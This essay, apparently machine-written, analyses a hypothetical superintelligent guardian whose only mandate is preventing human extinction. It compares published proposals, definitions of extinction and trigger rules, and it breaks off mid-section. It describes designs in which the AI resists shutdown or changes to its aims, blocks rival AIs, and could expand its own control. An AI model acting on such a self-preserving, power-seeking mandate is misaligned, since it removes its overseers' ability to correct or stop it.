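# What a Guardian Superintelligence That Only Prevents Human Extinction Would Still Permit

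## A superintelligence with one duty: preventing human extinction

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that protects humanity from certain catastrophes. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every cognitive task. A guardian also has a mandate, which specifies the catastrophes it may stop, and enough power to stop them anywhere in the world. Philosophers and AI researchers have outlined several such machines since the 2000s, usually with a long list of duties. A guardian with an extinction-only mandate has the authority only to prevent human extinction.

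Suppose such a guardian works exactly as its builders intended. Five people in a rented laboratory assemble a virus that spreads as easily as measles, causes no symptoms for months and would eventually kill everyone. The guardian detects the work, ruins the samples and disables the equipment, and most of the world never hears of it. Some years later, two nuclear-armed states go to war. The guardian forecasts about a billion deaths, many from famine after smoke spoils several harvests, and several billion survivors. It could disable the missiles as easily as it ruined the virus, but it does not intervene because the war would not cause extinction, and about a billion people die.

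The guardian works as designed in the second half of this story. It could have stopped the war, but it had no authority to do so. The story simplifies two things. First, the guardian is certain that the war will leave survivors. A real guardian would have only a probability, so its mandate would need a trigger rule, a clause that sets how probable or how direct a threat of extinction must be before the guardian acts. Second, the guardian chooses the smallest intervention that works. The mandate does not strictly require this, because it limits the guardian's purposes but not its methods.

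The best-known reason for drawing the line between the virus and the war comes from a comparison by Derek Parfit, which Nick Bostrom (2012) quotes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion. The extinction-only mandate's line falls between the second and third outcomes. But Parfit's reason concerns the loss of the future, which people can also lose without dying out.

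### The case for having a guardian at all

A guardian would hold more power than any government ever has, so the case for building one has to start from a danger that governments cannot handle. Bostrom describes such a danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would soon make the same discovery, and confiscation would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Deterrence would not stop the few people who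 would destroy a city whatever happened to them, a group Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means that states cannot reliably stop every individual on their territory, that nothing can reliably stop the states, and that human motives vary as widely as they do now. The danger could come from lone killers, from a technology that rewards whichever state strikes first, or from one that tempts billions of people into small acts that add up to ruin. Bostrom finds two remedies that work in general: policing good enough to intercept almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to bind states. Both might have to exist before the dangerous technology is discovered, since it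 could be misused within hours or days. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not judge whether the remedies are worth their dangers, such as a despot inheriting the surveillance system.

Bostrom illustrates the policing half with a system that still relies on people. Everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones, AI software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide whether to send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than one per cent of world GDP. A guardian would take over the officers' work and, for the threats in its mandate, the work of global governance.

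The argument supports a much broader guardian than the one in the story. Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade, and he gives the version about existential risk a separate name. Fifteen per cent of roughly eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so the war that the guardian watches falls just short on deaths and might well qualify on GDP. Bostrom also makes a rough guess about how destructive a black ball would be. If a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number might be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everybody. On that guess, an extinction-only guardian would have clear authority to act in one case out of five, at least until repeated use of a lesser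 weapon threatened extinction.

A guardian that can do any of this is also a singleton, or very nearly one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be one. The definition requires only the ability to do these things, so a guardian that never taxes anyone still qualifies if nobody could stop it from doing so. Bostrom also allowed for a superintelligent singleton whose subjects would hardly notice it, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", and this description fits the machine that ruined the virus.

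He wanted a singleton because it could solve coordination problems such as arms races, a wasteful scramble to colonise space, and the capture of enormous resources by whoever first gains a decisive technological lead. His main worry was that a bad singleton would leave people nowhere to escape to and no rival to overtake it. The extinction-only guardian carries this risk, yet it solves an arms race only where the race would end in extinction, and it leaves the other coordination problems to states, which have so far failed to solve them. To fulfil even this one duty reliably, the guardian has to watch laboratories and computing centres, block any rival AI that could overpower it, and survive attempts to switch it off.

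### The nearest proposals

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would keep the planet under control while people work out what sort of future they want. It would be cleverer than people by about as much as people are cleverer than apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots, with connections to robot factories, building systems and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. Its other goals would be to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things such as food, water and housing, to block technologies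 that would interfere with this work, and to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

That list doesn't mention extinction separately, but the nanny would prevent it as part of preventing involuntary death in general. Goertzel's reasoning is close to Bostrom's. He holds that nobody can halt technology, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that human institutions will be less and less able to keep watch. He adds that a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good future, which is his most contested premise. He also considers very long restraints on technology undesirable, which explains the handover. He compares the machine to a nanny who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

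*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes four levels of AI nanny. Goertzel's superintelligence is the highest. Below it are a network of narrow AIs that acts as a police force, and a large AI, built by an international project, that relies more on stored knowledge than on quick thinking. The lowest level is a surveillance system with little intelligence of its own that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI. Like the extinction-only guardian, this system has a single duty, but that duty is to suppress a technology, regardless of what that technology would have done.

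*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the fullest recent design. An AI alignment researcher wrote the post after a week at Forethought, a research organisation. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The name comes from the night-watchman state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and keeps its own monopoly on force. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the concept. In the post's scenario, the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, the technical problem of making AI trustworthy is largely solved, and there is a year or two left to reach an agreement. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had worked on a very similar idea, under almost the same name, in 2022. The night watchman's duties are as follows.

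- It keeps the peace between states and stops large catastrophes such as a genocide or the release of an engineered virus, while national police deal with ordinary murders.
- It observes the world closely enough to do this, as unobtrusively as it can.
- It prevents or audits any training run that might produce a competing superintelligence, and it improves itself so that it can safely allow other AIs to become more capable.
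- It resists attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed in advance.
- It stops premature claims to space. If Singapore bought the rights to a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to settle it, the night watchman would stop the probes.
- It prevents other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that nobody can later change from within, such as an authoritarian regime that AI enforces for ever.
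- It prevents underhanded negotiation, extortion in particular.

In the post's example of the first duty, Russia prepares to invade Poland and the night watchman announces that the invasion cannot succeed. If Russia went ahead, the night watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. The author concedes that China might refuse to sign without an exception for Taiwan. So a broad guardian's mandate can also have exceptions, though these would come from bargaining rather than principle.

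Several readers thought the list was far too long. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* described a "Guardian AI" that would at first intervene only to stop people from creating other powerful self-improving AIs. The commenter added that stopping self-replicating weapons, including engineered pathogens and future nanotechnology, was probably also necessary to prevent extinction, but warned that general peacekeeping would be far harder. Another objected that no major power would give up war as a last resort. This reader argued that if extinction is a real danger, nobody should burden the machine with settling international conflicts, and if it is not, the builders should aim much higher. This is the closest the discussion comes to defending the extinction-only mandate, but it is not a very good defence because it ignores the possibility that several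 other disasters of similar size are real dangers too.

Some of the differences are easier to see when each design faces the same four cases.

| Design | A virus that would kill everyone | A war that kills a billion | A permanent dictatorship that AI enforces | Ordinary disease and scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-only guardian | Stops it | Permits it | Permits it | Leaves them alone |
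| The commenter's "Guardian AI" | Stops it | Permits it, unless someone uses self-replicating weapons | Permits it, unless the regime builds a self-improving AI | Leaves them alone |
| Night-watchman ASI | Stops it | Stops it, barring negotiated exceptions | Stops it | Leaves them to governments |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Stops it | Probably stops it, as involuntary death | No stated duty; the nanny itself is in control for up to 200 years | Works to abolish them |

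None of these proposals describes a guardian that prevents only extinction. The commenter's version comes nearest, but it chooses which threats to stop by their cause rather than their result. It would stop a self-replicating weapon that could kill at most ten million people, but not an asteroid on course to kill everyone. The extinction-only guardian would permit the weapon and deflect the asteroid.

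### Four ways to lose the future

The war, the dictatorship and the scramble for space are different kinds of loss, and Bostrom's work on existential risk is the usual way to classify them. He defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future. He divides such catastrophes into four classes based on their relation to technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.

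Human extinction, in this scheme, means that humanity dies out before it reaches maturity, as the virus in the laboratory would have caused. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. For example, a nuclear war might wreck industry so thoroughly that the survivors' descendants never rebuild it. Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that can't be put right. Bostrom's least controversial example is a small population that ekes out a miserable existence in a ruined ecosystem while great technological powers lie unused. Subsequent ruination, the fourth class, means that a civilisation matures well and then permanently loses its prospects, perhaps after meeting hostile extraterrestrials.

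The extinction-only mandate covers only the first of these classes. The guardian would not help the survivors of the nuclear war or the small population living in misery, and it would not stop extraterrestrials who kept some humans alive as captives. It would fight extraterrestrials who meant to kill everyone, even though Bostrom classifies extinction after maturity as ruination. He also counts any intelligent descendants of humanity as "humanity", so a mandate that protected only the biological species would define extinction differently.

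In 2012 Bostrom remarked that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. He thought the other three classes were comparably serious, since each could destroy a similarly enormous amount of value. He defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but says that identifying flawed realisation or ruination takes a value judgement. A wish to keep value judgements out of the mandate might therefore explain why the guardian ignores flawed realisation and ruination, but not why it should ignore permanent stagnation, such as a collapse from which nobody recovers.

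The guardian could even cause such a loss itself. If it were free to choose its own methods, it might halt all invention, since that would rule out every black ball still in the urn. Bostrom rejects this policy for human governments partly because a complete halt would mean permanent stagnation, which is itself an existential catastrophe. An extinction-only mandate gives the guardian no reason to avoid this. The guardian in the story therefore has to use the smallest intervention that works, and anyone who wanted to build one would have to write that requirement down.

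Turchin and colleagues rank the possible outcomes of advanced AI by how well people fare, and the second-worst is a world in which a group of people survives and may rebuild civilisation to some extent. They call that outcome unacceptable, but it would count as success for a guardian whose only duty is to prevent extinction. Whether such a machine is worth wanting therefore depends on exactly what it would permit and on what its builders would gain, in safety or public consent, by limiting it to that duty.

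## What counts as human extinction

A machine could seemingly follow an order to prevent human extinction without judging how people ought to live, because whether any people exist is a question of fact. Bostrom accordingly treats extinction as a descriptive matter, unlike flawed realisation, which involves a value judgement.

Defining "human" requires a value judgement, even if applying the definition does not. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Homo sapiens fits this definition today, and other beings might fit it later. He chose the broad wording because he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species coincide with what people have reason to value. Somebody who cares about the species itself would choose a different definition.

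Torres (2025) argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what the term covers and what would be bad about it. Two people can agree that humanity must survive even though one wants to preserve Homo sapiens and the other hopes that something better will replace it. Torres (2023) had already raised this problem in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, about the 22-word statement in which AI scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Torres suspects that some prominent signatories cared less about Homo sapiens than about its digital successors. That is a hostile guess about their motives, but the wording is ambiguous even if the guess is wrong. The ambiguity did little harm in a one-sentence appeal, but a guardian would act on a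 particular interpretation of "human extinction".

### Three possible definitions

Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction and describes three of them in the article on AI. In terminal extinction, Homo sapiens disappears completely and permanently. In final extinction, it disappears and leaves no successors. In normative extinction, it leaves successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The guardian's builders could use any of these three definitions.

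- Under a species definition, extinction happens when no Homo sapiens is left.
- Under a successor definition, it happens only when Homo sapiens and everything that took its place have gone.
- Under a value definition, it happens when no being is left that carries on what people have reason to value, so a world full of successors can still count as extinct.

All three definitions are in use. The EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, uses the species definition in its wiki entry *Human extinction*, which defines the term as the "destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens". Bostrom uses a successor definition.

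In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) first consider a similar definition of an existential catastrophe, "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like it because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand, but they reject it because of a hypothetical case. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and nobody survives. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although the regime caused the worst of the damage. They still recommend talking about "extinction risk" wherever that term is adequate.

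The extinction-only guardian would apply the simple definition as it stands. It would let the regime take over, and thousands of years later it would save everyone from the volcano, which would allow the regime to continue.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, revises the species definition into a value definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. She also thinks that the end of Homo sapiens need not be a catastrophe. If other beings, evolved or artificial, replaced humans, the result could be fine from an impartial point of view, provided that they had the two properties that make humans special, intelligence and sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad). These beings need not live on Earth, since people might settle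 elsewhere, but they must originate there, because the survival of an unrelated alien civilisation would be no consolation. Her resulting definition is the "premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

That is close to Bostrom's definition with the word "sentient" added. Greaves rejects it as a definition of existential catastrophe because it leaves out collapse and permanent dictatorship, but an extinction-only mandate leaves those out deliberately. The word "premature" is harder to apply to such a mandate. Bostrom takes it to mean "before technological maturity", which would end the guardian's duty just as humanity became most capable. Without that limit, the guardian would have to delay extinction for as long as physics allows, and it might ration energy among the living to do so.

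### Seven cases

The table applies the three definitions to seven cases, using Greaves's wording for the value definition. "Permits it" means the guardian does nothing because the case does not count as extinction. An upload is a mind moved from a brain to a computer that reproduces the brain's workings.

| What happens | Species definition | Successor definition | Value definition |
|---|---|---|---|
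| A disaster leaves only a few thousand people, in a sealed colony | Permits it, if the colony can sustain itself | Permits it, on the same condition | Permits it, on the same condition |
| Nobody is alive, but frozen embryos remain | Unclear: is an embryo a human being, and must extinction be permanent? | Equally unclear, unless the machine that tends the embryos counts as a successor | Intervenes, unless extinction must be permanent |
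| Everyone alive is sterile | Intervenes | Intervenes, unless successors are ready to take over | Intervenes, unless sentient successors are ready to take over |
| Everyone becomes an upload | Intervenes | Permits it | Permits it, if uploads are sentient |
| People gradually turn themselves into another species | Intervenes before the last Homo sapiens is gone | Permits it | Permits it, if the new species is intelligent and sentient |
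| Conscious AI replaces everyone | Intervenes | Permits it | Permits it |
| Machines without experience replace everyone | Intervenes | Permits it | Intervenes |

The embryos reveal a problem with the definition of terminal extinction, which requires the species to disappear forever. If a machine thawed the embryos after a thousand years and raised them, the species would never have gone extinct under this definition, but until then nobody could have known whether it had. A guardian that trusted its own ability to grow new people could let everybody die and still judge that it was preventing extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, avoids this problem with a minimal definition, under which extinction has happened if humanity had members at one time and has none at a later time. The guardian's builders would still have to decide whether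 an embryo is a member of humanity, which people already disagree about for other reasons.

Bostrom's wording has the same gap on a longer timescale, because a new intelligent species could evolve on Earth long after humans died out. He still treats human extinction as a catastrophe, since a replacement might never evolve or might lack the qualities that people have reason to value. The safest wording would require that some people be alive at every moment.

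Sterility is awkward in another way, because nobody dies early. The last generation grows old, and nothing "destroys" its members in the sense the wiki entry suggests. If an engineered infection caused the sterility, the guardian could cure it and few people would object. But people might also choose to have no children. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone that procreation is wrong, after which the species dies out over 120 years. Torres holds an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and would find nothing bad in this story if the arguments were honest and nobody was coerced. Torres also quotes an opponent of this view, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

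None of the three definitions mentions consent, so a guardian working from any of them would act as if Sidgwick were right. It could avoid forcing anyone to become a parent by raising children itself from stored cells, but it would still be overruling a decision every living person had made.

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the replacements are conscious. Torres illustrates this difference with two worlds in which people work, write poetry and go to bars in exactly the same way, but in one of them nobody experiences anything. A guardian could not tell these worlds apart by watching what people do. Under the value definition, it would need a correct theory of consciousness before it could decide whether to stop a mass upload. With a wrong theory, it might forbid a harmless change that people wanted, or allow the last conscious being to disappear.

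Even a correct theory might not settle the matter. Greaves points out that if machines without sentience replaced humanity and then created many other beings with good lives, the outcome need not be a catastrophe. Her wording would still require the guardian to stop those machines. Because the wording only approximates what she cares about, a guardian that follows it literally will sometimes prevent an outcome she would have welcomed.

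### How few people are enough

A single survivor keeps the species in existence, but only for a lifetime. A guardian that looks further ahead needs a population that can reproduce indefinitely. Torres reports that the minimum viable population, below which there is too little genetic diversity for the species to persist, may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people, though Torres gives this rough range only in passing. A colony of 3,000 people could therefore be twenty times the minimum or less than a tenth of it. Even 40,000 people is only one in 200,000 of those now alive. A guardian might manage with fewer than the minimum if it stored sperm and eggs and arranged who had children with whom.

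So a guardian can fulfil its duty by keeping only a small group of people alive, and the rule that it should use the smallest intervention that works might lead it to do so. In the case of the virus, raiding one laboratory is plainly the smaller intervention. But if thousands of laboratories could make the virus, and stopping them all meant watching everyone on Earth, sealing off 40,000 volunteers would interfere with far fewer people. The virus would then get out and kill everyone else. The builders could tell the guardian to count those deaths against the colony plan, but that would give it a second duty, to save lives in general.

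In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a similar case, in which a catastrophe leaves a tiny population, perhaps one man and one woman, that can just about feed itself and reproduce but can never rebuild. A strict total utilitarian would prefer this to extinction, provided that the survivors' lives were worth living. She doubts that anyone who works on existential risk would take much comfort in the survival of a few happy people. She says humanity seems to be over even though members of the species are still alive. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing, and she sees no good answer to how many trees make a forest. She takes this as a sign that a headcount alone misses what people mean by humanity.

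The guardian's builders could still require a headcount of at least a million living people, or seven and a half billion. But there is no biological reason to choose a figure above the viable minimum. If they chose the higher number, the guardian would have to stop the nuclear war it ignored in the story, because a billion deaths would leave only about seven billion people. Choosing the number means choosing how many deaths to tolerate, which is a value judgement.

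Under the successor definition, much less of humanity has to survive. Torres notes that a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so "humanity" would survive by Bostrom's definition. The guardian also originated on Earth and can develop language, science and technology. If a computer counts as life, as Torres assumes, the guardian would fulfil its mandate by continuing to exist, even if every human died.

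Bostrom can hardly be faulted for this, since he was defining a field of study and had other categories for such outcomes. For example, he classes a world of machines without consciousness as a flawed realisation, which is still an existential catastrophe. An extinction-only guardian's mandate has no other category to cover such a world. Greaves's added word closes the gap only if the guardian isn't sentient, and its builders may not know whether it is. They would do better to state in the mandate that the guardian itself does not count.

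### Keeping people as they are

Defining humanity as a species prevents the machine from passing itself off as humanity, but it also prevents people from all becoming something else. Bostrom writes that if people altered themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with today's humans, the change need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. A guardian with a strict biological mandate could therefore cause one existential catastrophe while preventing another.

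Transhumanists want to use technology to move beyond present human nature. If everyone followed them, Homo sapiens would end, and a definition of extinction based on species would count this as a disaster even though transhumanists would consider it a success. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, calls this the Problem of Good Extinction.

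Suppose that over ten generations parents edit their children's genes, first to prevent inherited diseases and then to give them longer lives and sharper senses. No single child in this line is the first member of a new species. The guardian has no reason to object to any of the edits as long as enough unaltered people live somewhere else. It has to act only when the unaltered population nears the viable minimum. It must then either stop the remaining people from editing their children's genes or raise a few thousand unaltered children in each generation from stored cells. Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban is therefore too strong for a guardian that accepts a small unaltered population, since nearly everybody could change. But some people would have to stay unaltered, or be born for that purpose, to keep that population viable.

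A looser definition removes the quota and the protection it provided. The essay describes an uploaded mind that thinks far faster than any person, makes enough copies of itself to form a society, and quickly takes over. By Bostrom's definition, humanity would survive this even if the people who never agreed to it died. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that people should engineer their own extinction if this would free resources for artificial creatures with much better lives. A guardian with a value definition would have no authority to stop someone from carrying out that plan against everyone else's will. Torres likens such an immense mass killing to genocide rather than to the murder of all humanity, and an extinction-only mandate does not cover genocide.

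In most of these cases, whether a transformation is welcome or dreadful depends on whether the people concerned agreed to it. A better mandate might protect living humans and any descendants who became different through freely chosen changes. Somebody would then have to make another moral judgment about what counts as a free choice when the alternative is poverty, or when a superintelligence has done the persuading.

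Finneron-Burns would define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She defends including bodies with Bernard Williams's idea that it can matter to us that our own kind writes the music, though it may make no difference to the universe which species does. Under her definition, humanity ends if machines replace humans, however happy and cultured the machines are, which is the answer many people would want. Humanity also counts as extinct if a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, or if a world government makes every life wretched. An extinction-only guardian that used this definition would have a broad mandate, because it would have to protect culture and prevent universal misery.

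### What is left of neutrality

According to Greaves, people arrive at descriptive definitions like these by starting with an evaluative idea, such as a terrible loss, and replacing it with factual terms that they believe pick out the important cases. Their choice of terms draws on their own beliefs about what matters and what is likely to happen, so someone with other beliefs may think the terms pick out the wrong cases. The species definition looks more like plain biology than Bostrom's does, but it comes from the same process.

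Choosing to prevent extinction isn't neutral either. Greaves lists several positions on which premature extinction might not be very bad, or bad at all, including some that prioritize reducing suffering and some that stress the harm people do to animals. Anyone who holds one of these positions would see the guardian as enforcing someone else's ethics.

The definitions agree about many threats. If an asteroid or an engineered virus kills everyone and leaves nothing intelligent behind, humanity is extinct under all of them. Bostrom compares the concept of existential risk to that of democracy. Anyone can see without making a value judgement that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, but other cases require one. The same is true of extinction, and one of the disputed cases is the danger that prompted the 2023 statement. If an AI killed everyone and carried on by itself, humanity would be extinct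 under the species definition but not under the successor definition. Under the value definition, the answer would depend on whether the AI was sentient.

The builders therefore can't be neutral when they write the guardian's mandate, but the guardian can be neutral when it applies it, counting living people without asking whether they are free, happy or well governed. The version closest to ordinary usage would count only living members of Homo sapiens and require a self-sustaining population at every moment. Under that mandate, the guardian couldn't substitute itself or frozen embryos for the human race, but it would still regard a world with 40,000 survivors as a success.

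## Collapse, and how close to extinction a threat must come

The guardian has to act before extinction happens, so it must rely on forecasts. Extinction is easy to forecast from a virus that infects and kills everybody, but most dangers are less direct. A war or a famine leaves survivors, who may recover, live on in poverty or die out generations later. The instruction "prevent human extinction" does not specify what the guardian should do in such cases, so the mandate's trigger rule has to.

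The collapse of civilisation is a hard case for any trigger rule because it can kill most people and leave the survivors in danger for centuries.

### Three possible triggers

The guardian's builders could choose among three kinds of rule.

- Under a strict rule, the guardian acts only against an event that would itself kill everyone, or leave too few people to sustain the species.
- Under a threshold rule, it acts against any event whose chance of causing extinction is higher than a fixed number, p.
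- Under a minimising rule, it does whatever makes the total probability of extinction as low as possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a regional crisis has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war that would kill 90 per cent of the world's population. Suppose also that the survivors of such a war would have a 0.5 per cent chance of later dying out. The crisis then carries a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction (2 per cent of 0.5 per cent).

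| Trigger rule | The war (0.5% chance of extinction) | The regional crisis (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Permits it | Permits it |
| Threshold, p = 1% | Permits it | Permits it |
| Threshold, p = 0.1% | Stops it | Permits it |
| Minimising | Stops it | Steps in |

About 7.2 billion people die in the war if the guardian permits it. Their deaths do not affect any of the verdicts in the table, which depend only on the small chance that everyone else dies later.

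A serious argument supports the minimising rule. Bostrom supposes that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, which would allow at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. On that figure, a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction means an expected loss of a trillion lives, and a guardian that ignored the crisis would look negligent. But the minimising rule gives the guardian no reason ever to stop. After settling the crisis, it could lower the risk a little further by taking away both countries' weapons, and further still by choosing their governments. It might even favour a world dictatorship. The requirement to use the smallest intervention that works hardly restrains it, because a larger intervention will usually work slightly better.

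A threshold lets small risks add up. If the guardian tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, humanity's chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used the same annual figure, which implies a risk of 9.5 per cent per century.

A large risk can also stay below a threshold if it is divided among many decisions. If a war consists of a hundred decisions that each add 0.005 per cent to the risk of extinction, a guardian with a threshold of 0.1 per cent will allow every one, although together they add about 0.5 per cent, the whole risk of the war. The builders could instead give the guardian a budget, a maximum total extinction risk that it may tolerate each century. A budget would count the small risks together, but it would also make the guardian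 responsible for everything that contributes to the total.

A very low threshold has another weakness, which follows from a point Bostrom makes about unlikely disasters. When an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, the chance that the analysis is wrong can easily be much higher. Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its analysis is wrong, and a 5 per cent chance of extinction if it is. The risk is then 0.05 per cent, about 500 times the original estimate, and almost all of it comes from the guardian's doubts about its own analysis. A guardian with a threshold of 0.01 per cent would act on those doubts, and many of its alarms would be false.

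The builders must also decide whether the guardian should count its own help. The 0.5 per cent in the example is the chance that the survivors die out if nobody helps them. But the guardian could still deflect asteroids and cure plagues after the war, and at worst it could keep a small colony alive. If it counts this help, the war carries almost no risk of extinction, and a guardian with a threshold of 0.1 per cent will permit it. A more capable guardian would therefore permit more. The builders could avoid this by telling the guardian to estimate every risk as if the guardian itself did not exist.

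If an extinction-only guardian runs on human power stations and needs human factories for spare parts, it would have a strong reason to stop a war that would destroy them, because losing them would leave humanity without a guardian. It might then protect civilisation only because it depends on that infrastructure.

### From collapse to extinction

How the threshold rule applies to a real war depends on how likely the survivors are to die out. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez judges whether each of three catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. She uses "collapse" to mean that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government, fail at the same time for more than six months.

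| Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The 90 per cent case resembles the war in the example. Rodriguez draws on models in which a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C, but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5 to 10°C. Farming would probably remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in South America and central Africa. Elsewhere people would starve or fight over what was left. She expects leftover food and supplies to last the survivors between about a year and a decade, giving them time to learn to fish and farm. The cold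 would lift within ten years. Her best guess is that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive.

Radiation does not change her conclusion. In the largest nuclear war modelled, which uses 10,000 megatons, lethal fallout covers about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so she scales the area down to at most 7.5 per cent of the hemisphere's land. Billions of people could live in that area, but large parts of the world would remain habitable.

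She is optimistic mainly because survivors would live in scattered groups, all of which would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If there are n groups and each has the same independent chance q of dying out, the chance that they all die out is qⁿ. She applies this to the 800,000 survivors of her worst case. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. If each group's chance is 99 per cent, the chance of extinction rises to 45 per cent.

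Rodriguez thinks 90 per cent is as pessimistic as one should be, but nobody has data to distinguish 90 per cent from 99. A guardian with a threshold of 1 per cent would permit this catastrophe if the figure were 90 per cent and stop it if it were 99. The calculation also treats the groups' fates as independent, so, as she acknowledges, it understates the danger if the same cold, disease or distrust affects all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a single shock that kills every group. The total risk then rises from 0.02 per cent to just over 2 per cent, almost all of it from that shock.

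Rodriguez estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. But she puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, so a virus that spared 8,000 would leave enough to sustain the species. A strict guardian that accepted her minimum would do nothing about the virus, even though Rodriguez would expect humanity to die out. It would act only if it used a higher minimum, such as the 40,000 at the top of the range that Torres reports.

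Readers disputed Rodriguez's estimates in both directions. One commenter on her post thought a pandemic that killed half the world would not cause a collapse, because the survivors could keep the better half of the farms and power stations running. This commenter also put the risk in the 90 per cent case lower than she did, and saw most of the danger in a future war with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon and billions of drones that hunt people down. Another expected workers to stay at home during such a pandemic, halting industry, and thought starving people might then hunt to extinction the animals they depended on.

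A third reader accepted that a collapse was unlikely to kill everyone directly, but worried that the survivors might regain nuclear or biological weapons before they regained law, treaties or a balance of power. A partial collapse might be more dangerous than a complete one, because some groups would still be able to use such weapons. Rodriguez expects fighting to die down once there is enough food for everyone, but people who have lost nearly everyone they know may also fight for revenge. By her own account she spent only an hour or two on conflict in each of the first two cases, and it is one of the weaker parts of her analysis.

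Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. War between great powers is the standard example. A collapse would be another, if the survivors were worse at controlling dangerous technology than people are today. A strict guardian ignores risk factors because they do not kill everyone by themselves, but a minimising guardian has to attend to all of them, including mistrust between governments and a slowing economy if these make war more likely.

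### Collapse without recovery

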